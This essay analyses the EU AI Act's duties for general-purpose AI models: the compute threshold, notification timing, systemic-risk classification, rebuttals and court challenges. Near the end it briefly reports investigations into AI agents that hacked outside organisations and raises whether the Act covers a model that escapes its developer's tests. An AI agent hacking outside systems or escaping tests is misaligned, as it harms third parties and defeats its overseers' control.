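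Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety law and fundamental rights protection. They analyse the problems this causes using path dependence, the tendency of institutions to build on what they already have. Path dependence can explain why the Commission started from product law in 2021, but on that basis alone we would expect models to need some form of conformity assessment too. Kaminski (2026) describes the general-purpose provisions as a later addition that departs from the product safety framework, which is closer to what happened.

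The wish to protect European developers is much better documented. France, Germany and Italy wanted rules under which "European players can emerge", and warned against unnecessary administrative burdens. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies building foundation models. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the governments also feared that if the rules covered only the largest, mainly American, developers, customers would trust smaller European providers less.

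The three governments opposed a stricter tier for some foundation models and wanted no sanctions at first, but the final Act has a stricter tier and fines. Their pressure probably helped keep the duties light and may have discouraged anyone from proposing an outside check. It cannot have removed a conformity assessment from Article 28b, because the Parliament had not asked for one there.

The most convincing reasons for not extending the high-risk procedure to models in 2023 are the lack of a defined purpose and of standards. Political pressure and a tight schedule then made negotiators less likely to invent a new procedure. They could also draw on another EU law, which regulated large technology companies without assessing products before launch.

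### What the legislators took from the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, including social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It sets basic duties for all online platforms, and the Commission designates the largest for stricter supervision. The largest must assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections. The DSA does not require a platform to obtain permission before it launches. The EU's e-commerce directive of 2000 prohibits member states from requiring prior authorisation simply to provide an online service.

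Kutterer finds the same structure in the model rules, with general transparency duties for all providers and stricter duties for a small group. She also compares the safeguards developers build into models with platforms' moderation of harmful posts, since in both cases a company tries to identify and limit harm from a service with many uses. Codes have a similar role in both laws. Under the DSA, companies can use them to reduce systemic risks, backed by enforceable rules. The comparison is her interpretation of the December 2023 deal, but the similarities between the two laws are easy to see.

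| Feature | Largest platforms under the DSA | Models with systemic risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the stricter class | At least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, followed by designation | More than 10^25 training operations, or a Commission decision |
| Main duty | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Company's own promises | The Commission can make commitments binding | The Commission can make commitments binding |
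| Maximum fine by the Commission | 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Regular outside check | Independent audit at least once a year | None required by the Act |

Binding commitments work much like a settlement. A company under scrutiny offers steps such as adding a safeguard, and the Commission can make the offer legally binding. This suits a regulator that cannot specify every safeguard in advance, because the Commission can negotiate a remedy for a particular risk. It also makes the Commission's role very different from a notified body's.

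Legislators based the procedure for contesting a model's classification on the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of large "gatekeeper" companies. A platform that objects to its designation under the DSA has to go to court, as Zalando and Amazon did, but a gatekeeper can first present counterarguments to the Commission. Kutterer suggests that legislators gave model providers a similar opportunity because so little was known about the risks specific to highly capable models.

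Legislators did not copy the DSA's annual audit, which would have given models a regular outside check without delaying their release. There were also reasons not to treat models exactly like platforms. Kutterer notes that a developer selects the data for its model, while users supply most of a platform's content. A platform also reaches the DSA's threshold only after attracting a very large audience, but the AI Act's training threshold can identify a powerful model before it has any users, early enough for the Commission to review it before release.

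### The case for approval before release

Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made a prominent case for prior approval in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published during the EU negotiations. They argued that the most capable models posed an unusual combination of problems. Dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed in testing, developers could not reliably stop people from misusing a deployed model, and capabilities could spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation to people who would ignore safeguards.

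Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report to the government, and ways to make developers comply, including licensing. A licensing authority can prevent a dangerous release instead of only punishing violations afterwards. They compared licensing with the rules in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where companies need official permission for high-risk activities. A government might require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly even to develop one. But they thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023, and reserved it for cases where a model could cause large-scale harm and other forms of regulation seemed inadequate.

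The paper had suggested identifying potentially dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them, and gave 10^26 operations as an example. EU legislators adopted a similar trigger. The Spanish compromise used the same figure, and negotiators later lowered it to 10^25. Above that threshold, however, the EU required notification and risk management instead of a licence.

None of the main negotiating texts proposed a licence, so the negotiators did not have to answer the argument for one. France, Germany and Italy came closest to answering it when they argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, that untested rules would hold back innovation, and that any sanctions should follow evidence of actual failures. This position makes sense for many everyday harms. If a bank uses a language model to reject loan applications unfairly, the bank's system is the obvious place to intervene,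 and refusing to license the model would also block thousands of harmless uses.

This argument is less persuasive for the harms that concerned Anderljung and colleagues. If a model can help someone carry out a biological attack, the danger comes largely from the model's capabilities, and evidence of failure could come only after an attack.

Uncertainty about measurement is a stronger objection to licensing. Kutterer notes that smaller models trained on more and better data can outperform larger ones, so any fixed computation threshold becomes less accurate over time. If the threshold wrongly places a harmless model in the stricter class, its developer has to do extra testing and paperwork, but under a licensing system the same mistake could keep the model off the market. A licensing authority would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and in 2023 neither the EU nor the standards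 organisations had an agreed answer. It would need enough skilled staff to test the models itself, or developers would wait for a decision based mainly on their own test results.

Better tests would weaken that objection, but the case for a licence also depends on whether a release can be reversed. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, the Commission can order the developer to restrict access when a danger emerges. If the developer has published the weights, people may already have copies that no order to the developer can retrieve. A licensing decision before publication could then prevent harm that later enforcement could not.

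## The two-week notification and why it delays nothing

A provider whose model reaches the threshold for systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks, often months before release. This gives the Commission early warning, but the Act doesn't provide for a licensing decision, regardless of whether the developer publishes the model's weights.

### What triggers the duty

Article 52(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires a provider to notify when its model has high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a). Read literally, this would require developers to compare their models with the best rival models before they knew whether to notify. In practice they count operations, because the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations.

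For now, the European Commission recognises only two triggers for notification in its 2025 guidelines. The first is that a model's training has passed or will pass 10^25 operations. The second is that a company has modified someone else's high-impact model so heavily that it becomes the provider of a new one. For example, if a developer trained an open-weight model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations and another firm trains it further with 6 × 10^24, the second firm must notify the Commission because it has used more than a third of the original amount, even though its own training is below 10^25.

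The Commission could add other triggers, such as benchmark scores, through delegated acts. Until then, according to its FAQ, it does not expect a notice from a provider whose model stays below 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, unless the Commission has designated the model as posing systemic risk.

That reading is easier to apply than the article's own wording, but also narrower. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, and the computation that produced the large model doesn't count towards the small one's total. The small model might then match the most advanced models while staying below the threshold, and the Commission would have to find it by other means.

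### When the two weeks start

The provider must notify "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the requirement "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". Two weeks is the outer limit, so a provider that has its figures ready on the first day should not wait until the fourteenth.

Article 52 does not specify how certain the provider must be. In *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the legislators explain that training takes "considerable planning", including the allocation of computing resources in advance, so providers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. This assumption is realistic, because the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, and few companies spend that much without a plan.

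Under the European Commission's guidelines, a notice may be due even before training is complete, if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to reach the threshold. Since providers allocate computing resources before the large pre-training run, they should also estimate the total computation before it begins. If the estimate reaches 10^25, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, they should keep monitoring their actual and expected computation for the rest of the model's life.

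The law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025) that the Commission's earlier consultation paper had not covered notification in detail. The final guidelines made it explicit that a notice could be due before training ends, and so before release.

But "known" and "reasonably likely" are different standards. A company that has planned a large training run but is still waiting for its chips may think the model is likely to cross the threshold without knowing that it will. The Court of Justice could decide that "known" requires more certainty. The guidelines also don't specify when a provider is considered to know, which might be when the board approves the run, when the company signs a contract for computing capacity or when an engineer makes an estimate. A cautious provider will count the two weeks from the earliest of these.

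The two-week period can also start after release. If a provider releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24, the model crosses the threshold while customers are already using it, and the provider then has to notify the Commission.

A new product name does not necessarily require a new notice. The Commission counts a provider's later versions as the same model, so the provider could notify once and then release several upgrades under different names.

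### Estimating the computation in advance

The guidelines offer two ways to estimate training computation. One starts from the design of the model. For certain large language models, the approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The factor of six is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Computing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more.

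The formula is meant for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Some other designs use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so a provider would have to count the operations in each pass through the model.

Suppose a company plans a dense model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

The planned total is 80 per cent above the threshold, so the permitted 30 per cent margin of error gives the company no reason to hold back its notice. Even if the true figure were 30 per cent lower, it would be about 1.3 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold.

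The other method starts from the hardware. The provider multiplies the number of chips by the time they run in seconds, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reach. About 5,800 chips, each running at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, would also perform 1.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The provider can use each method to check the other. Using less precise numbers to speed up training does not reduce the total, because the Commission counts all operations equally.

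Plans close to the threshold are harder to judge. With only 8 trillion tokens, the same model would need 9.6 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, just under the threshold. But fine-tuning also counts, so if the company intended to use more than 4 × 10^23 operations for it, the planned total would already exceed 10^25.

### From approval to release

Suppose the company approves its plan for the larger run on 1 March. Training begins on 1 April and runs for 90 days at 2 × 10^23 operations a day, so the total passes 10^25 after 50 days. The company releases the model in the EU on 1 October.

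| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company approves the plan |
| 15 March | Last day to notify, if the plan makes the crossing known |
| 1 April | Pre-training begins |
| About 21 May | The total passes 10^25 operations |
| 4 June | Last day to notify, if the period starts only at the crossing |
| End of June | Pre-training ends |
| 1 October | The company releases the model |

On the Commission's reading, the company knows from its approved plan that the model will cross the threshold, so the notice is due on 15 March, 200 days before release. If the period started only when the model crossed the threshold, the notice would be due on 4 June, still 119 days before release and more than three weeks before the run ends. The later date would make little sense for this company, which had known since March how large its model would be.

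In this example the Commission learns of the model long before customers can use it. The company needs that time to train, test and prepare the model, and would need it even without the two-week period.

Suppose instead that a company plans to release a smaller model on 1 October. Late in September its engineers decide on an extra round of fine-tuning, and on 28 September they realise that this will take its total training compute over 10^25 FLOP. The company must notify without delay, and by 12 October at the latest. It also has the other duties that come with a model of this class, but Article 52 does not require it to postpone the release until it has notified.

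### What the notice contains

The notice must include the information necessary to demonstrate that the requirement "has been met". The past tense is awkward when training has not begun, so the Commission accepts an estimate. The provider should give the number of operations to two significant figures, such as 1.8 × 10^25, and describe how it arrived at the number, including any approximations it used where precise information was missing. It should also document its assumptions and the uncertainty in the estimate.

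If the provider believes that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, it may file its arguments with the notice.

The Commission's list of what the notice should cover does not include test results, a risk assessment or a description of safeguards. Most of these could hardly exist yet if the company has not started training the model. The list also omits a planned release date, which is a little surprising because one purpose of the notice, under Recital 112, is to help the AI Office anticipate releases. The Office can ask for this information, and the legislators hoped that providers would "start to engage" with it early.

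Providers file the notification through EU SEND, an online platform for sending confidential documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. An authorised representative can file on behalf of a provider based outside the EU. Providers also use EU SEND to report serious incidents.

### No waiting period and no clearance

Article 52 does not forbid a provider from continuing to train the model or releasing it after notifying the Commission. It imposes no standstill obligation like the one in the 1983 directive on national technical rules. The Commission does not have to approve the notice or reply to it. It must make a decision only if the provider has submitted arguments against the classification, and the article sets no deadline for that decision. The provider's duties continue until the Commission decides.

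The Commission's silence therefore has no legal effect, whereas an authority's silence on a plan for real-world testing eventually counts as approval. A model provider doesn't have to wait for a reply, but it also can't cite the lack of one as evidence that the Commission considers its model safe.

EU merger control is an example of a notification requirement with a standstill obligation. Regulation 139/2004 covers mergers and takeovers between companies whose turnover exceeds certain limits. Under Article 7, with narrow exceptions, the companies may not complete the deal until they have notified it and the Commission has cleared it. The Commission normally has 25 working days for its first review, or 35 if the companies offer concessions or a member state asks to take over the case. It then clears the deal or opens an in-depth investigation, during which the companies must keep waiting.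 If it misses the deadline, the deal counts as cleared.

Merger law lets companies file when they are ready, because they can't close the deal until they file, and delay hurts them more than it hurts the Commission. It therefore doesn't need a rule like the two-week limit. A model provider loses no time by failing to notify, so the AI Act has to set a deadline and back it with fines.

Adding the merger deadline to the AI Act's notice would achieve little. If the company in the example had to wait 25 working days from 15 March, the period would end in April, more than five months before release. The Commission would have only a plan to examine, and could hardly judge the risks of a model that did not yet exist. In a merger, the companies, their market shares and the terms of the deal already exist when the parties file. A useful standstill would need a second notice, filed once the provider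 had a finished model and test results, and a rule for later upgrades.

The lack of a standstill matters most for open-weight models. The legislators acknowledged in Recital 112 that early notice was "especially important" for models planned for open-source release, because compliance measures might be harder to implement after release. With 200 days' warning, the AI Office has time to contact the developer, ask about its safeguards and raise objections. The notice may achieve much of what a review would if the developer listens, but it does not itself give the Office any means of delaying the release if the developer refuses.

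### What is known about notifications so far

The first notices were due by 16 August 2025, although the Commission could not yet fine a provider that missed the deadline. No official count of notifications has surfaced since. In late 2024 the Commission wrote that only "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk, which gives a rough idea of how many providers it expected to hear from at first. In its answers to common questions, the Commission later called notification one of the more straightforward duties and wrote that it expected providers to send their notices "without any further delay". The word "further" suggests that some notices were late, although the Commission may only have meant the phrase as a reminder.

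Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property and trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first list. As of early October 2026, no list appears to have been published, and the Commission's page for Article 52 links to its guidelines but not to a list.

The Commission has been reluctant to give details elsewhere too. It did not name the companies that received its first formal questions about safety in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the German technology site heise, reports that in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission declined to discuss which model versions were available in the EU.

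A notice filed before training can reveal how large a model a company is planning, which competitors would like to know, so there is good reason to keep it confidential. That reason is much weaker once the model is on sale, and a list of released models need not include the computation figures.

Without the list, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a provider has notified the Commission of a particular model. A company that builds on the model can ask the provider, but it has no official record to check the answer against. It is therefore largely up to the AI Office and the scientific panel to find models that providers should have reported. If they find one, the Commission can itself designate the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* reproduces the legislators' explanation of this power.

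## How a model is classed as a systemic risk and how a provider can contest it

A model is automatically classed as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk, even if its training used fewer operations. The route to classification determines when the stricter duties begin and how the provider can object.

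### Automatic entry above 10^25 operations

Under Article 51(1)(a), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is classed as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as measured with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The Commission is supposed to specify those tools in delegated acts. Until it does, nearly every case will depend on the presumption in Article 51(2), which requires only a count of operations.

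Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is classed as a systemic risk as soon as it meets the condition, and its provider has the stricter duties from then on. No official has to confirm the classification, and the Commission may never make a decision about the model.

*Recital 111* of the AI Act treats the number of operations used to train a model as only a rough measure of its capability. It says the full range of a model's capabilities might be better understood after release, when people interact with it. It calls 10^25 operations an "initial threshold" that the European Commission should adjust as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, and supplement with benchmarks.

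Article 51(3) lets the Commission do both by delegated act. The Parliament and the Council don't have to reopen the AI Act for this, but either can block the change within three months, a period they can extend by another three. As of 27 July 2026, the Act still set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

It isn't obvious whether the computation threshold should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. But the class is meant for models that match the most advanced ones, and as the most advanced models use more computation, a fixed threshold covers more models that are well behind them, which is a reason to raise it. No single number can solve both problems, so benchmarks would probably help more than a new threshold.

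The Commission has ordered research on how to categorise models. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), assembled a pool of experts for this work between September 2024 and June 2025. Their six reports include one on training thresholds and others that propose frameworks for categorisation.

### Designation by the Commission

Article 51(1)(b) covers models that have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of models in the automatic group. The Commission decides this case by case, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). It must take into account:

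- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
- the computation used for training, or substitutes such as the estimated cost, time or energy consumption;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
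- its impact on the internal market through its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex does not weight its criteria or set a minimum score. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so the Commission could designate a fairly small model that performs unusually well, such as the distilled model that stays below the notification threshold. The Commission can also amend the criteria by delegated act.

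The Spanish compromise would have automatically classed a model with 10,000 business users as a systemic risk, but under the final Act that number is only a factor in deciding whether to designate it as one.

It is unclear whether a model could be designated for its reach alone. Article 51 refers to capabilities *or* impact, and under Recital 111 a significant impact through reach is also sufficient. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The provider of a popular but mediocre model could argue that its model cannot pose such a risk, however many people use it. The Commission could reply that the words "or an impact" would then have no purpose. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines the criterion for the Joint Research Centre, but it doesn't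 commit the Commission to a position, and only the courts can settle the point.

The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. According to the Commission, the panel has 60 independent experts, whose tasks include advising on classification. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the implementing rules, which require at least a simple majority of the members to vote for an alert. With 60 members, that means at least 31 votes.

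The European Commission's *Article 90* page lists what an alert must contain: a contact point at the provider, a description of the facts, and the panel's reasons. The panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. Oddly, Article 52(4) mentions only the first ground as a trigger for designation, although the second is the one about classification. This makes little practical difference, because the Commission can act on its own initiative after reading any alert. It can also respond to an alert by testing the model.

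Article 52(1) also lets the Commission designate a model when the provider should have notified it of the model but did not. The stricter duties then apply from the date the model met the condition, which may be long before the decision, and the provider may be fined. If the Commission instead designates a model under the Annex XIII criteria, the duties begin only when it informs the provider.

### Arguing against the presumption

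A provider that has to notify can contest its model's classification when it files the notice. Article 52(2) lets it present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

In practice the provider has at most two weeks to put its case together once it knows the model will cross the threshold. If it learns this from its training plan, the model won't exist yet. The European Commission's guidelines therefore accept forecasts, including predicted benchmark scores based on scaling analyses, which use the results of smaller models to estimate how a large one will perform. The guidelines also strongly advise providers to describe the model's design, data and training techniques, the tools it will use and the amount of text it can handle at once.

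The burden of proof is on the provider, which can argue that its model will not match the most advanced models and so lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission will ask whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That word comes from the equivalent procedure in the Digital Markets Act, not from Article 52, and it suggests that a merely plausible argument will fail. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, which helps a provider whose model is only just above it.

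The provider can also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities and argue that it still poses no systemic risk. This looks much harder. The Commission will not accept planned or existing safeguards as a reason, because it regards them as a way to manage a risk that still exists. For example, a promise to filter dangerous answers would not exempt a model. The guidelines give no example of a characteristic that would be enough, and it is hard to think of one for a model that matches the best in the world.

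Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision and let it respond. The provider can see the file, except for other parties' secrets, and the final decision must give reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps, whereas the Digital Markets Act gives the Commission 45 working days to decide whether to designate a company as a gatekeeper.

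Filing a rebuttal doesn't suspend the stricter duties, so a slow decision hurts the provider more than the Commission. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end only when it informs the provider of that decision.

If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the provider must still notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the provider learns that the information it gave was substantially incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the same model later under Annex XIII.

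### Asking for a reassessment

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask the Commission to reassess it, but only once six months have passed since the designation. Under Article 52(5), the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". If the Commission confirms the designation, the provider must wait another six months from that decision before asking again. There is no deadline for making a request.

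A provider that requests reassessment must again make the case for it, and the Commission has more discretion than it does with a rebuttal. The Commission must take the request into account but is not required to reassess the model, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a reply.

A provider's duties almost certainly continue while the Commission considers a request, because nothing in Article 52 suspends the designation. The guidelines do not address this question.

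| | Rebuttal | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Available to | A provider notifying a model that meets the condition | A provider whose model the Commission designated under Annex XIII |
| When to file | With the notice | At least six months after designation, or after a decision to maintain it |
| What the provider must show | That the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk | New reasons why it no longer does |
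| Commission's deadline | None | None |
| Duties meanwhile | Continue, according to the guidelines | Continue, on the natural reading of Article 52 |

These procedures leave at least two gaps for a provider that failed to notify the Commission and was designated under Article 52(1). It cannot request reassessment, which is available only for designations under Article 52(4). It has also missed the normal time for a rebuttal, unless the Commission accepts arguments with a late notice. This may be a deliberate penalty for failing to notify, but it is hard on a company that honestly miscounted the operations used to train its model.

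The other gap affects older models. A model that entered the class automatically in 2025 may be far behind the leading models by 2028. Article 52 gives its provider no express way to ask for removal, because the time for a rebuttal has passed and there is no designation to reassess. The Commission could solve this by raising the threshold or agreeing to hear new arguments, but the provider can't force it to do either.

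### A translation model just over the threshold

Suppose a company plans a model that translates, summarises and drafts official documents in the EU's 24 languages. The company expects to use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train it. The model will be excellent with documents but poor at programming, science and planning.

The company should first check whether Chapter V applies at all. If the model could only translate, the company could argue that the model was too narrow to count as general-purpose, like a speech-transcription model, and that no notice was needed. But this model also summarises and drafts, which weakens that argument, so we will assume it is general enough.

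With the permitted error of 30 per cent, the true count could be as low as 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. A more precise estimate might therefore remove the need for a notice.

If the estimate stands, the company notifies the Commission and files a rebuttal. In it, the company compares the model's forecast scores in programming, science and reasoning with the published scores of the leading models. It also explains that most of the model's data consists of official documents and their translations, and that the model is only 20 per cent above the threshold. This is about as strong a case as Article 52(2) allows, because it concerns capability rather than safeguards. The forecast is its weak point, because the Commission may doubt that a model of this size will stay narrow if large models often turn out to have abilities that nobody trained them for.

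Suppose a model's training passes 10^25 operations in May, and in July the Commission accepts the company's arguments that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The company must meet the stricter duties for those two months. If it later trains the same model to write software, it must notify the Commission again.

If the company had instead found a more efficient method and trained the model with only 8 × 10^24 operations, it would not have to notify the Commission or rebut a presumption based on training compute. But if 15,000 businesses in the EU registered to use the model, the Commission could presume that its reach gave it a high impact and consider designating it. Before the decision, the company would argue that the model's narrow abilities outweighed its popularity under Annex XIII, and that a model far behind the leaders cannot pose a systemic risk as Article 3 defines it.

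If the company lost, it couldn't repeat the same arguments six months later, because they wouldn't be new. A sharp fall in the number of business users or a large advance by rival models might count as new. If the company thinks the Commission was wrong from the start, it has to go to court, and the deadline for that passes well before it can request a reassessment.

### Going to court

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company challenge an EU decision addressed to it. The company can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the decision on the grounds that the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed EU law or misused its powers. It has two months from the day it is notified of the decision, plus the ten days the court's rules add for distance.

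A provider can go to court only against a Commission decision, such as one designating its model as a systemic risk or rejecting its rebuttal. Automatic classification involves no such decision because it follows from the Act itself. A provider that notifies the Commission without filing arguments against classification therefore has nothing to challenge in court until the Commission takes a later step against it, such as a fine.

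A provider that filed arguments and received no response can instead use Article 265 of the same treaty to formally call on the Commission to act. If the Commission has not defined its position within two months, the provider has another two months to sue for failure to act. If the provider wins, the Commission must respond, but its response may still be unfavourable.

Suing does not suspend the decision either. The company can ask the court for interim relief, but it must show that its case has some merit, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public interest in applying the law immediately. Ordinary compliance costs rarely qualify as irreparable harm.

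### How Zalando and Amazon fared

No court has yet ruled on the classification of an AI model, so the best guide is the litigation over the Digital Services Act. The Commission designated the online shops of Zalando and Amazon as very large platforms under that Act in April 2023.

Zalando disputed the count. The shop sells its own goods and also lets other companies sell through a "Partner Programme", and only the programme makes it an online platform under the law. Zalando used the programme's share of sales to estimate its audience at around 30 million people a month, below the threshold of 45 million. The Commission counted all of the site's users, more than 83 million. The General Court dismissed Zalando's action (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23*, 2025). It held that the Commission was entitled to count every user because Zalando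 couldn't tell which of them had seen the partners' offers.

A model provider with poor records may also struggle to prove that the Commission's total is too high if it cannot separate the computation that counts towards the threshold from excluded work, such as safety tests.

Amazon challenged the law itself, arguing that imposing these duties on marketplaces violated its freedom to conduct a business, its right to property and other fundamental rights. The General Court accepted that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business and could be costly, but held that preventing systemic risks justified them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23*, 2025). It also found that the legislature had broad discretion and that a threshold based on user numbers was neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate.

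An AI company that attacked the 10^25 threshold as arbitrary would probably face the same test. It might have a stronger factual argument, because training computation measures danger only indirectly, while the number of users directly measures how many people a platform can expose to illegal goods. But a provider can rebut the AI Act's presumption, which makes the threshold easier to defend as proportionate. Challenging the Commission's reasoning in a particular case looks more promising than attacking the threshold itself. EU courts give the Commission discretion in complex technical judgements, but they check whether its facts are accurate and the evidence supports its conclusion.

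The closest precedent favours the Commission. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried to rebut the presumption that it was a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission rejected its arguments, and in July 2024 the General Court upheld the decision.

Amazon briefly obtained interim relief. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued General Court interim ruling in Amazon lawsuit against European Commission* explains that Amazon asked the court to pause its duties to publish a repository of its advertisements and to offer users recommendations not based on profiling. PYMNTS's *EU General Court Partially Suspends DSA Rules for Amazon* reports that the court granted part of the request on 27 September 2023. The court suspended publication of the repository, which Amazon said would reveal confidential information. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the suspension, finding that the public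 interest in applying the law outweighed Amazon's interests.

Model providers would find it harder to claim that kind of harm, because they send most of what the stricter duties require to the AI Office in confidence. The Commission must also protect trade secrets when it publishes its list of models with systemic risk.

Both cases may still be open. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Zalando to appeal court judgement on EU digital service law categorization* that the company would appeal, and Tar (2026) reported in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* that Amazon had appealed. Appeals to the Court of Justice are limited to points of law, and no judgment in either appeal appears to have been published by late October 2026.

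The General Court took more than two years to decide each case. A model may be obsolete by then, whereas a marketplace will be much the same business. A provider that won so late might gain a useful precedent for its next model but very little benefit for the one in dispute.

### No public designation so far

As of late October 2026, no designation of a model under the AI Act and no decision on a rebuttal appears to have been made public. Some may still have been made. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on rebuttals, and a model whose provider rebutted the classification successfully would not appear on the official list, even if such a list existed.

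On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a separate law from the AI Act, after its reported monthly users in the EU exceeded 45 million. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* gives January 2027 as the deadline for the additional duties. The designation applies to the service and doesn't determine whether the models behind it are classed as systemic risks under the AI Act.

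Leading developers may also see little point in contesting their classification. A company that advertises its model as one of the best in the world can hardly argue to the Commission that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. Rebuttals make more sense for providers of less advanced models, which cross the threshold mainly because computation has become cheaper.

The Commission's first known enforcement work concerns companies' conduct rather than the classification of their models. In October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to questions about safety and security, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations.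 Those incidents raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its developer's tests.

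## What a provider must do before release, and where the Act's reach begins

Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test depends partly on the duties its developer already has at that stage. Articles 53 to 55 set out those duties but give very few dates. Most of the dates come from the Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025 and which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. A provider that follows both will have tested its model and written several long documents by the day of release, but it won't have needed anyone's permission to release it.

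### Duties for every provider

Under Article 53, a provider must draw up technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model and what the evaluations found. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the Code's transparency chapter, which requires a signatory to have this documentation ready when it places the model on the market. The signatory must also keep the documentation up to date and retain old versions for ten years after release.

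The AI Office sees the file only if it asks, so the file may stay with the provider for years. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may ask only for the items it strictly needs. Companies that build on the model receive their own part of the documentation, and the provider normally has 14 days to answer their further questions.

The copyright policy has to exist much earlier, because the European Commission expects a provider to apply it throughout the model's lifecycle. A provider that wrote one in the week of release would already have collected its data and trained the model on it.

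Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union before release. The representative must verify that the documentation exists and that the provider has met its duties, keep a copy of the documentation for the AI Office, and answer the Office's requests. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why. A provider that released a model without a representative would infringe Article 54, so a resignation just before release could cause it problems. But the provider could appoint someone else without the Office's approval. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that being based in America does not put a company out of the regulator's reach.

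### What Article 55 adds

Article 55 sets out the stricter duties for models with systemic risk. These duties expressly cover risks from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. Recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular" before the first placing on the market and for appropriate measures throughout the model's lifecycle. The European Commission reads this as a continuous duty, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

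The article does not specify which tests a provider must run, how much risk is acceptable or how soon "without undue delay" is. The Code's chapter on safety and security deals with these questions.

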